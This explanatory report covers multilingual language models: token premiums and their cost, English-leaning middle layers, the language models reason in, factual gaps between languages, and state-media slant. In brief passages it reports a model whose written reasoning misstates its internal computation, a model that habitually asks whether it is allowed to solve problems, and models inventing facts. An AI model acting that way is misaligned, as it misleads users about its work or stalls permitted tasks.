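The languages with the highest premiums all use non-Latin scripts. These scripts usually have more bytes per character, less training text and, often, vowel marks that the old word rule cuts off. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, separated the first two causes by training 11 tokenizers on different mixtures of English and Ukrainian, whose Cyrillic letters take two bytes each. With no Ukrainian in the mixture, a Ukrainian word needed 7.89 times as many tokens as an English one. A 10% share of Ukrainian reduced this to 1.55. With only Ukrainian, the ratio was 0.85, so the two-byte letters did not keep the token count high once the tokenizer had enough merges for them.

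Dobrovolskyi also tokenized word lists in five languages that can be written in either Cyrillic or Latin script. GPT-4o's tokenizer needed fewer tokens for the script more common on the web in each language, which was Cyrillic for Ukrainian and Kazakh, and Latin for Serbian, Moldovan and Azerbaijani. Three-byte scripts can also come close to parity. Petrov and colleagues measured premiums of 1.01 for Bengali, 1.06 for Tamil and 1.16 for Hindi under the tokenizer of MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages.

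Yoruba has the opposite combination, a Latin alphabet and a high premium. Its premium of 2.37 under GPT-4o's tokenizer was the highest of the five languages that Roy and colleagues tested, above Tamil at 2.09. Their Yoruba text was machine-translated, but Câmara measured an even higher premium, 3.14, on the Universal Declaration. Yoruba's tone marks and the dots below some letters are a likely reason. A plain *e* takes one byte, whereas *ẹ́*, with a dot below and a tone mark above, takes five. Many Yoruba writers also leave the marks out online, so fully marked spellings are rarer in the training text than the number of speakers would suggest.

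How a computer stores a letter's marks can also affect the token count. Unicode allows the Vietnamese letter *ế* to be one character or an *e* followed by two separate marks, and the two look identical on screen. Under GPT-4o's tokenizer, Vietnamese has a premium of 1.50 on Churchill and Skiena's sentences but 3.56 on Câmara's text, probably because Câmara's text stores the marks separately. Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which combines such marks first, has a premium of only 1.47 on the same text.

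Long words are a less convincing explanation. Zulu, Xhosa and Shona attach many prefixes and suffixes to a word, so each form is rare and unlikely to get its own token. Somide finds that such languages have higher premiums than Hausa or Igbo and attributes this to their grammar. But Somide compares tokens per word, and longer words naturally contain more tokens. When Câmara compares whole texts, Zulu (1.62) ranks below Igbo (1.75) and Hausa (2.15).

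Some of the difference remains even when no language has an advantage in training. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes about 7,000 tokenizers, each built for one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of training text and the same vocabulary size, some languages needed considerably more tokens than others for the same content. A fairer mixture of training text would therefore reduce premiums but not make them all equal to 1.

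### What a premium of four costs

Companies that build services on someone else's model usually pay for each token, and they pay more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Somide's June 2026 prices for the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer are $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a thousand exchanges in English, each with a 200-token question and a 400-token answer, cost $4.50. The same exchanges would cost $18 in a language with a premium of 4, which is a little less than Urdu's premium under GPT-4's tokenizer.

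The ratio is often below four because some of the text stays in English. If the service puts 1,000 tokens of English instructions before every question, the totals become $7.00 and $20.50, a ratio of 2.9. A model that reasons in English also avoids the extra tokens for that part of its output.

These amounts are small for one person but large for a business. Somide estimates that a service answering a million requests a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The Amharic figure assumes that the same content takes as many words in Amharic as in English. With Churchill and Skiena's premium of 5.91, which compares whole sentences, it would be nearer $1.1 million. Somide estimates that the same Amharic service would cost $49,500 on Gemma 4, mostly because the price per token is about a ninth as high. The better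 tokenizer also produces about a third as many tokens. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) had already shown across 22 languages that the same content costs more in some than in others when every token has the same price.

The user also waits longer. A model writes one token at a time, so at 50 tokens per second the 400-token English answer takes 8 seconds and its 1,600-token equivalent takes 32. Reading the question is faster because the model can process all its tokens at once. But most models compare each token with all the earlier ones, so four times as many tokens require about sixteen times as many comparisons.

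Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. By Somide's count, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English. At a premium of 4, it holds the equivalent of about 26,000 English words, so the beginning of a long conversation is lost sooner and a service can supply fewer documents for the model to consult. Roy and colleagues estimate that, for Bengali in the Python lessons, a window of 128,000 tokens is equivalent to one of about 82,000 tokens.

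### Does a high premium make answers worse?

Languages with high premiums often get worse answers, but they also tend to have less training text, which could explain both the premiums and the worse answers. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects in English, French and African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. This relationship was statistically significant in 24 combinations, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. The paper acknowledges that differences in the amount of training text probably explain some of this.

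Somide found no such relationship. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between premium and GPT-4o's accuracy was only 0.039. Wolof had a low premium of 1.52 but an average accuracy of 37%, while Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and reached 59%. Swahili had nearly the same premium as Wolof and twice the accuracy, 74%, presumably because there is much more Swahili text to learn from. Fifteen languages are a small sample, though, and Amharic was the only one with a premium above 2.3, so the result is weak evidence about very high premiums.

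To get closer to the cause, Regmi and colleagues trained small models on English and Nepali, changing only the tokenizer's word rule, and tested how well each predicted unseen Nepali text. They measured the penalty for wrong predictions per byte, because the tokens differed. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the better rule had a 4.4% lower penalty. But its tokens were longer, so it had also trained on about three times as much Nepali text. They therefore trained the model with the old rule until it had covered the same text, which took 59% more computation. It still did 0.65% worse on Nepali, although it did better on English. They ran each version only once, so the 0.65% difference could be chance.

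Using fewer tokens doesn't always improve a model. In *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, Kim and Jung (2026) shortened the encoded text in many languages and found that their models performed about as well as before. According to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), performance improves as tokens get longer up to a point, then declines. Most low-resource languages have not reached that point, so they can still benefit from longer tokens.

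Overall, the amount of training text seems to affect accuracy much more than the premium does. Where a premium does lower quality, the main reason is probably that a training budget fixed in tokens covers less text. A better tokenizer won't help much with Wolof if the model was trained on very little Wolof text.

### Repairs

A larger vocabulary has room for more languages. Meta increased its vocabulary from 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4 and trained on far more multilingual text, and the average premium Somide reports for the Ethiopic script fell from 9.26 to 3.24. But the model has to store a list of numbers for each token, which takes up memory. In the small models that Regmi and colleagues trained, a vocabulary of 65,536 entries accounts for 67 million numbers, a quarter of the model, and one of 200,000 would need 205 million. A larger vocabulary also doesn't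 guarantee a lower premium. Qwen 3 has 152,000 entries and a lower average premium for African languages than Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 255,000.

Developers can instead divide the vocabulary more evenly between languages. Dobrovolskyi trained a tokenizer on equal amounts of Ukrainian and English and reduced the ratio of Ukrainian to English tokens per word from 2.22, under GPT-4o's tokenizer, to 1.30. The ratio fell partly because English got worse. Ukrainian words took 26% fewer tokens, but English words took 26% more. If English had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 1.63. Dobrovolskyi used fewer than a million words per language, so a tokenizer trained on more text might serve both better. Nobody has tested a model that uses this tokenizer. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes the merging step to favour whichever language is currently compressed worst,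 which slightly reduces overall efficiency.

Churchill and Skiena tried to avoid retraining by adding tokens to a finished model, a small version of Llama 3. They added one token for each missing character and gave it the average of the numbers for its old pieces. They then compared the model's internal state after reading the old and new versions of the same sentences, on a scale where 1 means identical. Traditional Chinese scored 0.98, Hindi 0.87, Bengali 0.72 and Amharic 0.62. These scores don't measure the quality of answers. The method also discards the order of the pieces by averaging them, and it doesn't help Ukrainian, whose letters are already in the vocabulary but which lacks longer tokens.

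A more radical fix is to drop the learned vocabulary and have the model read bytes or characters directly. This removes the effect of English-heavy training text on the tokenizer. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) describes it as eliminating the disparity while making sequences longer, but Petrov and colleagues found that the same content still takes over four times as many bytes in Burmese or Tibetan as in Chinese. English text also needs more tokens, since "hello" becomes five.

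Kim and Jung's method reduces the number of bytes. UTF-16, another standard way of storing Unicode text, uses two bytes for nearly all the characters that take three in UTF-8, but it also uses two for every English letter. Their tokenizer uses UTF-8 for characters that take one or two bytes in UTF-8, and UTF-16 for the rest. A byte such as 164 could belong to either encoding, so they give each encoding its own set of 256 starting tokens. The word नमस्ते starts at 12 tokens instead of 18, and "hello" still starts at five.

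For models that read bytes directly, this shortened the text by 29% to 33% in all 39 of the FLORES languages written mostly in three-byte characters, and lengthened it in none. The gains are smaller with byte-pair encoding, because merges already cover the common words. The second set of starting tokens also takes 256 vocabulary entries that could have gone to merges, less than 1% of a 32,000-entry vocabulary. At that size, the method reduced inequality between the premiums, measured by the Gini index, by 9.4%, compared with only 1.9% at 256,000 entries. The method would therefore help most in small models that run on a phone, which often have vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 entries.

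## Does a model work in English internally, and what errors follow?

After the tokenizer splits a question into tokens, the model replaces each token with a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers adjust these lists in turn, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The lists passed between layers aren't words in any language, but researchers can estimate what they represent. In many models they are closer to English words than to words in any other language, even when the question and the answer are both in Chinese.

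### Reading the middle layers

To predict the next token, the model compares the final list, *h*, with a stored list, *u*, for every token in its vocabulary. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists, adds up the results, and converts these scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(u_t · h) / (the sum of exp(u_s · h) over every token s)

The lists have the same length in every layer, so a researcher can put an earlier layer's list into the formula and see which token the model would output if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens.

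In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens, which decodes a next-word prediction from each layer, to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. Each prompt had one obvious next word. One gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur" ("flower"), so the model had to supply 花. The prompt contained no English, yet "flower" was the most likely word in the middle layers, and 花 overtook it only near the end. In the largest version of the model, which has 80 layers, no sensible word appeared in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese in the last ten.

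The researchers also tested German, French and Russian, and English usually came first in those languages too. The English stage was weakest when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. They suspect this is due to the tokenizer, because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones. A vocabulary with few tokens for a language might therefore push the model further towards English, as well as splitting the text into more tokens.

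The logit lens can be misleading because it only shows tokens from the vocabulary. If a middle layer represented the idea of a flower in no particular language, the lens would still show the nearest word, which in a mostly English model is probably "flower". Wendler and colleagues also found that most of the content of the middle layers didn't point towards any word. They concluded that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts are "biased toward English".

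### English pivot or shared concepts?

One reading of these results is that the model uses English as a pivot, translating a question into English, working out the answer and translating it back. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of which layers control the output language, describes an internal "English-thinking" phenomenon and cites the Llama 2 experiments as support. Wendler and colleagues prefer a second reading, that the middle layers hold concepts that all languages share and English words are the closest to them.

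A model can develop layers shared across languages without training on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a small model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its middle layers responded to several languages at once, in the same pattern as those of a model trained mainly on English. A model trained on 90% English text could still rely more heavily on English.

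Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a different approach in 2025 in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They split a model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how the features affect one another. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and then changed one part of the process at a time:

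- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
- They replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

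The operation, the concept and the language are therefore at least partly separate. Of the 27 shared features the researchers examined, 20 were active in all three languages. The shared features for "large" were still connected more directly to the English word, while other languages relied more on additional features. The researchers call English the "default" output. Their changes worked only when they set the features to several times their normal strength, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

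Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that the middle layers are not language-neutral. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through a small Llama model and averaged its internal representations for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. But a single representation is a list of thousands of numbers, which can encode both a concept and a language, and Wendler and colleagues also expected the middle layers to contain information about the target language. The result therefore rules out layers with no trace of language, but it doesn't rule out concepts that are shared across languages.

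Overall, the evidence favours a shared space that leans towards whichever language dominates the training text. Martins and Dunn mention earlier work on a Chinese version of Llama in which Chinese took the place of English. A more direct test would erase only the part of a middle layer that points to the word "flower", leaving the rest of the concept intact. If the model could still produce 花, it would not need the English word.

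### The language of written reasoning

Many assistants write out their reasoning in ordinary tokens, separate from the computation in their hidden layers. Anyone who knows the language can read this reasoning if the company shows it. Most open models write it in English, whatever language the user writes in.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tried to change this without retraining. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek hard problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 11 languages. When they told it which language to reason in, it used that language 46% of the time. It nearly always used English when told to reason in French, and mostly used Chinese when told to reason in Japanese. When they began its reasoning with a sentence in the requested language, the rate rose to 98%, but accuracy fell from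 26% to 17%. On much easier school mathematics, accuracy rose from 70% to 72%.

Much of that loss seems to come from too little training on reasoning in the user's language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained two versions of a Qwen model for each of five languages. Both versions were trained on about 10 billion tokens of the same questions and answers, but the reasoning was in the user's language for one and in English for the other. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

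| Language | All tests, own-language reasoning | All tests, English reasoning | AIME, own-language reasoning | AIME, English reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 75.0 | 55.7 | 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 62.1 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.3 | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 70.5 | 47.7 | 59.7 |

The average loss was only 1.9 to 3.5 points, though it reached 12 points on the AIME in Swahili. Even these figures may overstate the loss from switching from English, because the non-English reasoning was machine-translated from English and probably contained mistakes.

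The researchers then replaced the middle layers of the French model with those of a model trained to reason in English. The model still reasoned in French, and the swap recovered 89% of the loss. It recovered 60% in Swahili but only 27% in Chinese. This suggests that much of the skill is in middle layers that work for several languages, which fits the shared-space interpretation.

A model also needs enough text in a language before it can learn to reason in that language. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, rewarded two related models for reasoning in Japanese. The first had received extra pretraining on Japanese text and soon reasoned in Japanese every time. The second had not, and after 15,000 training steps only 6 of its 192 samples contained any Japanese reasoning. The first model did about as well as English-reasoning models on most English tests but worse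 on several Japanese ones, probably because most of its training problems were in English. It also scored below its parent model on three tests of social and moral judgement in Japanese.

Reasoning in a language therefore doesn't automatically bring cultural knowledge with it. However, *x1* (2026), which trains models to choose a reasoning language for each question, reports that reasoning in a culture's language still helps with recalling facts about that culture, even though larger models narrow the gaps between languages in mathematics. Jinnai's model had trained mostly on mathematics and code, so it may have lost some of its other knowledge.

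The main argument for having a model reason in the user's language is that the user can check the reasoning. A Hindi speaker who asks about paracetamol could see whether the assistant had assumed the patient was an adult or a child. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Multilingual Bridges* that only people who read English can check English-only reasoning. They trained a small model that reasons in the language of the prompt more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, although its training included reasoning in only 45. None of the larger models they compared it with did so every time. A model can also switch languages partway through its reasoning, which a test of final answers can't detect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, therefore labels the language of each sentence.

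Readable reasoning isn't necessarily an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit in parallel. Jinnai's model began 85% of its reasoning traces with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem, a pattern it had learned in training. Users can catch a wrong assumption or a faulty step by reading the reasoning, but they can't be sure that the written steps produced the answer.

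### Facts known in one language and missed in another

If all languages shared the same concepts perfectly, a model that knew a fact in English would know it in every language it understood. To test this, researchers have to separate knowing a fact from understanding the question. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school exams, professional exams and licensing tests such as driving tests. Native speakers checked the questions, and GPT-5.5 translated them into English. The table shows average accuracy across the languages, in percent. Guessing would score 25%. The last column covers facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk customs or regional dishes.

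| Model | Original language | English translation | Local facts, original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 58.3 | 59.1 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 | 59.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 29.5 |

The older Llama models do better when someone translates the question into English first, but the strongest 2026 models do better without translation. Translation can remove useful clues, so this doesn't mean that the newer models understand Tamil better than English. A question in Finnish about the voting age is probably about Finland, but its English version could be about any country. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the country doesn't matter, the advantage of the original language shrinks to 1.0 point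 for Claude and 2.7 for GPT-5.5, and translation errors could explain the remaining advantage.

Other tests give a similar picture for strong models. *Macaron* (2026), which uses human-written questions, found that models that reason before answering did almost equally well in English and local languages, while weaker models had larger gaps. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) partly conflicts with this. On questions unrelated to any culture, the models it tested did better in English than in any of 13 other languages. It argues that this advantage can hide a model's better recall of local culture in the local language. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating culturally specific tasks into English lowered accuracy by about 8 points, to 36.4%. Some facts are also hard to find in English. *MSQA* (2026) found direct English evidence for only 43 of its 913 non-English questions.

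Averages over many languages can hide poor performance in some of them. For *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about official statistics, such as Nigeria's fertility rate, and translated them into English. Answers are free text, so guessing rarely helps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about Nigeria.

| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
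|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points could be chance. Claude Opus 5 also graded all the answers, including its own. But the last three models clearly lose most of their accuracy in Yoruba, while the first three lose much less.

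The larger problem is that no model gets many of these facts right in any language. When the researchers asked the same questions about Britain and the United States, average accuracy in English was about 50%, compared with 20% for Nigeria. The weakness seems specific to statistics. In a separate English test covering all 54 African countries, their best model scored 26% on statistics but 96% on culture and 98% on politics.

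The British and American questions show the effect of language more clearly, because the models knew more of the answers. Average accuracy on them fell by almost half, from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yoruba. To find out why models did worse in Yoruba, the researchers asked them the Nigerian questions in Yoruba but let them answer in English. This raised accuracy by only 1.9 points, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked the facts and weren't merely unable to express them. They didn't try this with the British and American questions, so the result doesn't explain the losses there. A model might misread the Yoruba question, or understand it and still fail to retrieve the fact.

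Models seem to rarely misread questions on some other tests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) attributed most mistakes on the earlier version of INCLUDE to wrong facts rather than misunderstood questions. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model writes a language well.

Training text can remove the English advantage even in small models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), several models built for French, German or Italian did as well in that language as in English, or better. But a model built for a region can still score lower in its languages than a general-purpose model. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 31B with Sarvam 30B, a model pretrained with a focus on Indian languages. Gemma scored between 56.9% and 66.9% in ten languages, and Sarvam between 33.2% and 48.7%. Gemma scored 62.2%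 in English, lower than in at least one Indian language. In the first version of the test, every model had done best in English.

By 2026 the gap had therefore nearly closed for the strongest models on exam questions in many languages. It remains large for weaker models in languages such as Yoruba, and on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. On this test, the Chinese model Kimi 2.6 scored 51.7 in English but only about 37 in Spanish, French and German, which all have plenty of training text. The gap may be wider on longer tasks because a small misunderstanding at one step can cause errors in all the later ones.

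### Invented content

A model that lacks a fact can admit it or make something up. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found "can't answer" features that are active by default. Other features switch them off when the model recognises a name or topic. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it didn't know when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. Recognising a name can also switch off the "can't answer" features when the model lacks the fact it needs. The model recognised the name of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and credited him with a famous paper that he didn't write.

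These examples were in English, so they don't show whether the mechanism fails more often in other languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for *AI Misinformation Monitor*, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, more than half the responses either contained a false claim or gave no answer. The audit covered news topics, so the chatbots may have been repeating false stories from their sources rather than inventing them.

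### Wrong and mixed languages

Sometimes a model gives the right answer in the wrong language. Researchers call this language confusion, or off-target translation in translation tasks. The error is easier to understand if the model handles concepts and languages partly separately, as the Claude experiments suggest. Early layers identify the language of the prompt, and the last layers choose words in it. *LangFIR* (2026), which looks for features that can steer a model's output language, cites evidence that language-specific structure appears mainly in the later layers. A failure in those layers could put a correct answer in the wrong language, most likely one that is common in the training text. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the unrequested language was nearly always English or Chinese, the two most common in the model's training data.

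Closely related languages are harder to keep apart. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. Martins and Dunn collected 70 such sentences, which native speakers of both languages confirmed were ambiguous. In most layers of the Llama model, the sentences' internal positions were between the two languages, but from the fourth layer on they were closer to Spanish. A short Portuguese message might therefore get a reply partly or wholly in Spanish, although the experiment did not measure replies. Indonesian and Malay, or Croatian and Serbian, could cause the same difficulty.

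Unicode merges Chinese and Japanese characters, so 花 can be the same token in both languages, which makes such mixing harder to study. Jinnai could show with the logit lens that the Japanese-trained model moved away from English, but could not measure how far it had moved towards Japanese rather than Chinese.

### A practical case: US election questions

Millions of American voters speak Spanish, and a wrong or incomplete answer from a chatbot could make them lose their vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put the same questions to six AI models in English and Spanish in June 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 practical questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five containing a false or disputed claim. The models, which could search the web, gave 2,400 answers, and analysts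 compared the practical ones with official information.

Of the practical answers, 71% were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell least, from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. The researchers asked each question only once in each language, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where mistakes are more likely than in the country as a whole.

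About 64% of the decline came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials count after confirming the voter is eligible. Outdated or false answers rose from 12% to 18%. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices. Only 42% of the answers to "¿Puedo votar por correo?" ("Can I vote by mail?") were complete, 35 points fewer than in English. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, so the models weren't simply writing less.

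The models rejected false claims almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). This may be because journalists have debunked the best-known claims many times, whereas details of state election law get much less coverage.

Spanish uses the Latin alphabet and has a great deal of training text, so neither its script nor a shortage of data is a likely cause of the weaker answers. de la Fuente and colleagues argue that the models mostly had the knowledge and left it out. They may have done so because they searched the web less often in Spanish. In the study's section on false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links to sources, compared with about 3% of English ones. On the practical questions, fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without sources were complete. A developer could therefore improve the Spanish answers by making the model search as consistently as it does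 in English, without retraining it on more Spanish.

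## How does state-controlled text affect answers in each language?

The Spanish answers about American elections were mostly incomplete, not slanted. But a model's answers about a government's record can be more or less favorable depending on the language of the question. One possible cause is that some governments control much of what people publish in their language. For example, Chinese newspapers print articles scripted by the Communist Party's Publicity Department and publish little criticism of the party's leaders. A model trained on crawled Chinese web pages learns from text shaped by this control, even if the company training it is in California.

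Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They looked for state text in training data and in what commercial models had memorized, measured the effect of training on it, and checked whether commercial models answer as the explanation predicts. They acknowledge that no single study is decisive.

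### From newspapers to training data

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared both with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training collection derived from Common Crawl.

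Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest copying. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above it. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. Most of the matching web pages shared only some passages with the state text.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The proportion was higher among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24%, and was highest for those about full meetings of the party's Central Committee. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

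Documents that match state text are 41 times as common in CulturaX as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts state text wherever it has been copied, but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. Searching for copied Wikipedia text in the same way reduces the ratio to 12.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the second study tested their models directly. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially typical of state-coordinated text and gave each model the first ten words. Five models each completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases almost exactly. The models did at least as well on these as on common phrases from other Chinese web pages. If a model can finish such a phrase, its training data probably included the phrase, but the source may have been an ordinary web page that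 quoted the original.

### Training a model on scripted news

A model could memorise official phrases without adopting the opinions in them. The third study tested whether the text changes answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics, dates and lengths
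- web pages from CulturaX that had little or no overlap with state-coordinated text.

The researchers then gave every version the same post-training, on about 6,700 mostly English examples, so that it could answer questions. They used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model without the extra pretraining. If the text had no effect, each version should have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

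After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so together they contained at most about 3.3 million tokens. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by a smaller amount.

The win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, and some changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 examples of scripted news, it described China as a democratic country and referred to "people's democracy". The version trained on other state-controlled news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on web pages still described China as autocratic.

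All the versions had the same post-training, so the differences between them must come from the Chinese text. The web pages also made the answers more favourable, so Chinese and English answers would probably differ somewhat even if nobody had scripted the news. Scripting seems to increase that difference.

The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in Chinese written with traditional characters and in Japanese, and smaller in Korean, which matches how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

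The experiment is only a rough imitation of commercial training. The researchers trained the model on the Chinese text last, and more recent training text tends to influence a model more. The effect also shrank when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that post-training in the user's language can offset some of what a model learns earlier. But they found the same general pattern in Llama 3.1, a newer model.

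### Asking in Chinese and in English

If commercial models were trained on the same text, their answers about China's government should also be more favourable in Chinese. The fourth study compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 to questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing the language of the original prompt. When the question was about China, they chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

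In a larger test of four models, automatic judges found the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so a generally more polite style in Chinese can't explain the results.

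The researchers had written these questions themselves, so the fifth study used 822 real messages to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. The result was similar. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in their ChatGPT sample began with Chinese politics. In about half of those, the user wanted a piece of writing, often for school or work, so a slanted answer could end up in a student's essay.

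These audits measure how much answers differ between two languages, not how accurate either answer is. English text has its own slant, and the more favourable answer is sometimes the more accurate one.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Poland and India (for Hindi), that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Spanish would be unsuitable because no single government controls most of what people write in it. In all, the researchers asked four models nearly 5,000 questions about these countries' institutions and politicians, in English and in the national languages. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

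The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in the other language. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly harsher.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including, for some, having much less text online. The researchers addressed part of this problem by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern largely disappeared, so these languages don't simply produce kinder answers about every country. People in some of these countries might still write more respectfully about their own government even without censorship. Only six of the 37 countries are in the lowest category of press freedom, and the researchers traced state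 text into training data only for China.

The questions are also an imperfect measure of support for a government. About a quarter of them concerned named politicians, and in most countries half of those politicians were in opposition. The researchers report that the pattern held across question types.

### The repeat on 2026 models

Most of the audits of commercial models dated from 2023 and 2024, and companies had largely retired those models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the main audits on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the paper's companion website, reports that all nine models tested, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, still favoured China's leaders and institutions more in Chinese. The link with press freedom also remained. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general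 readers in Good Authority, shows this link for GPT-5.5.

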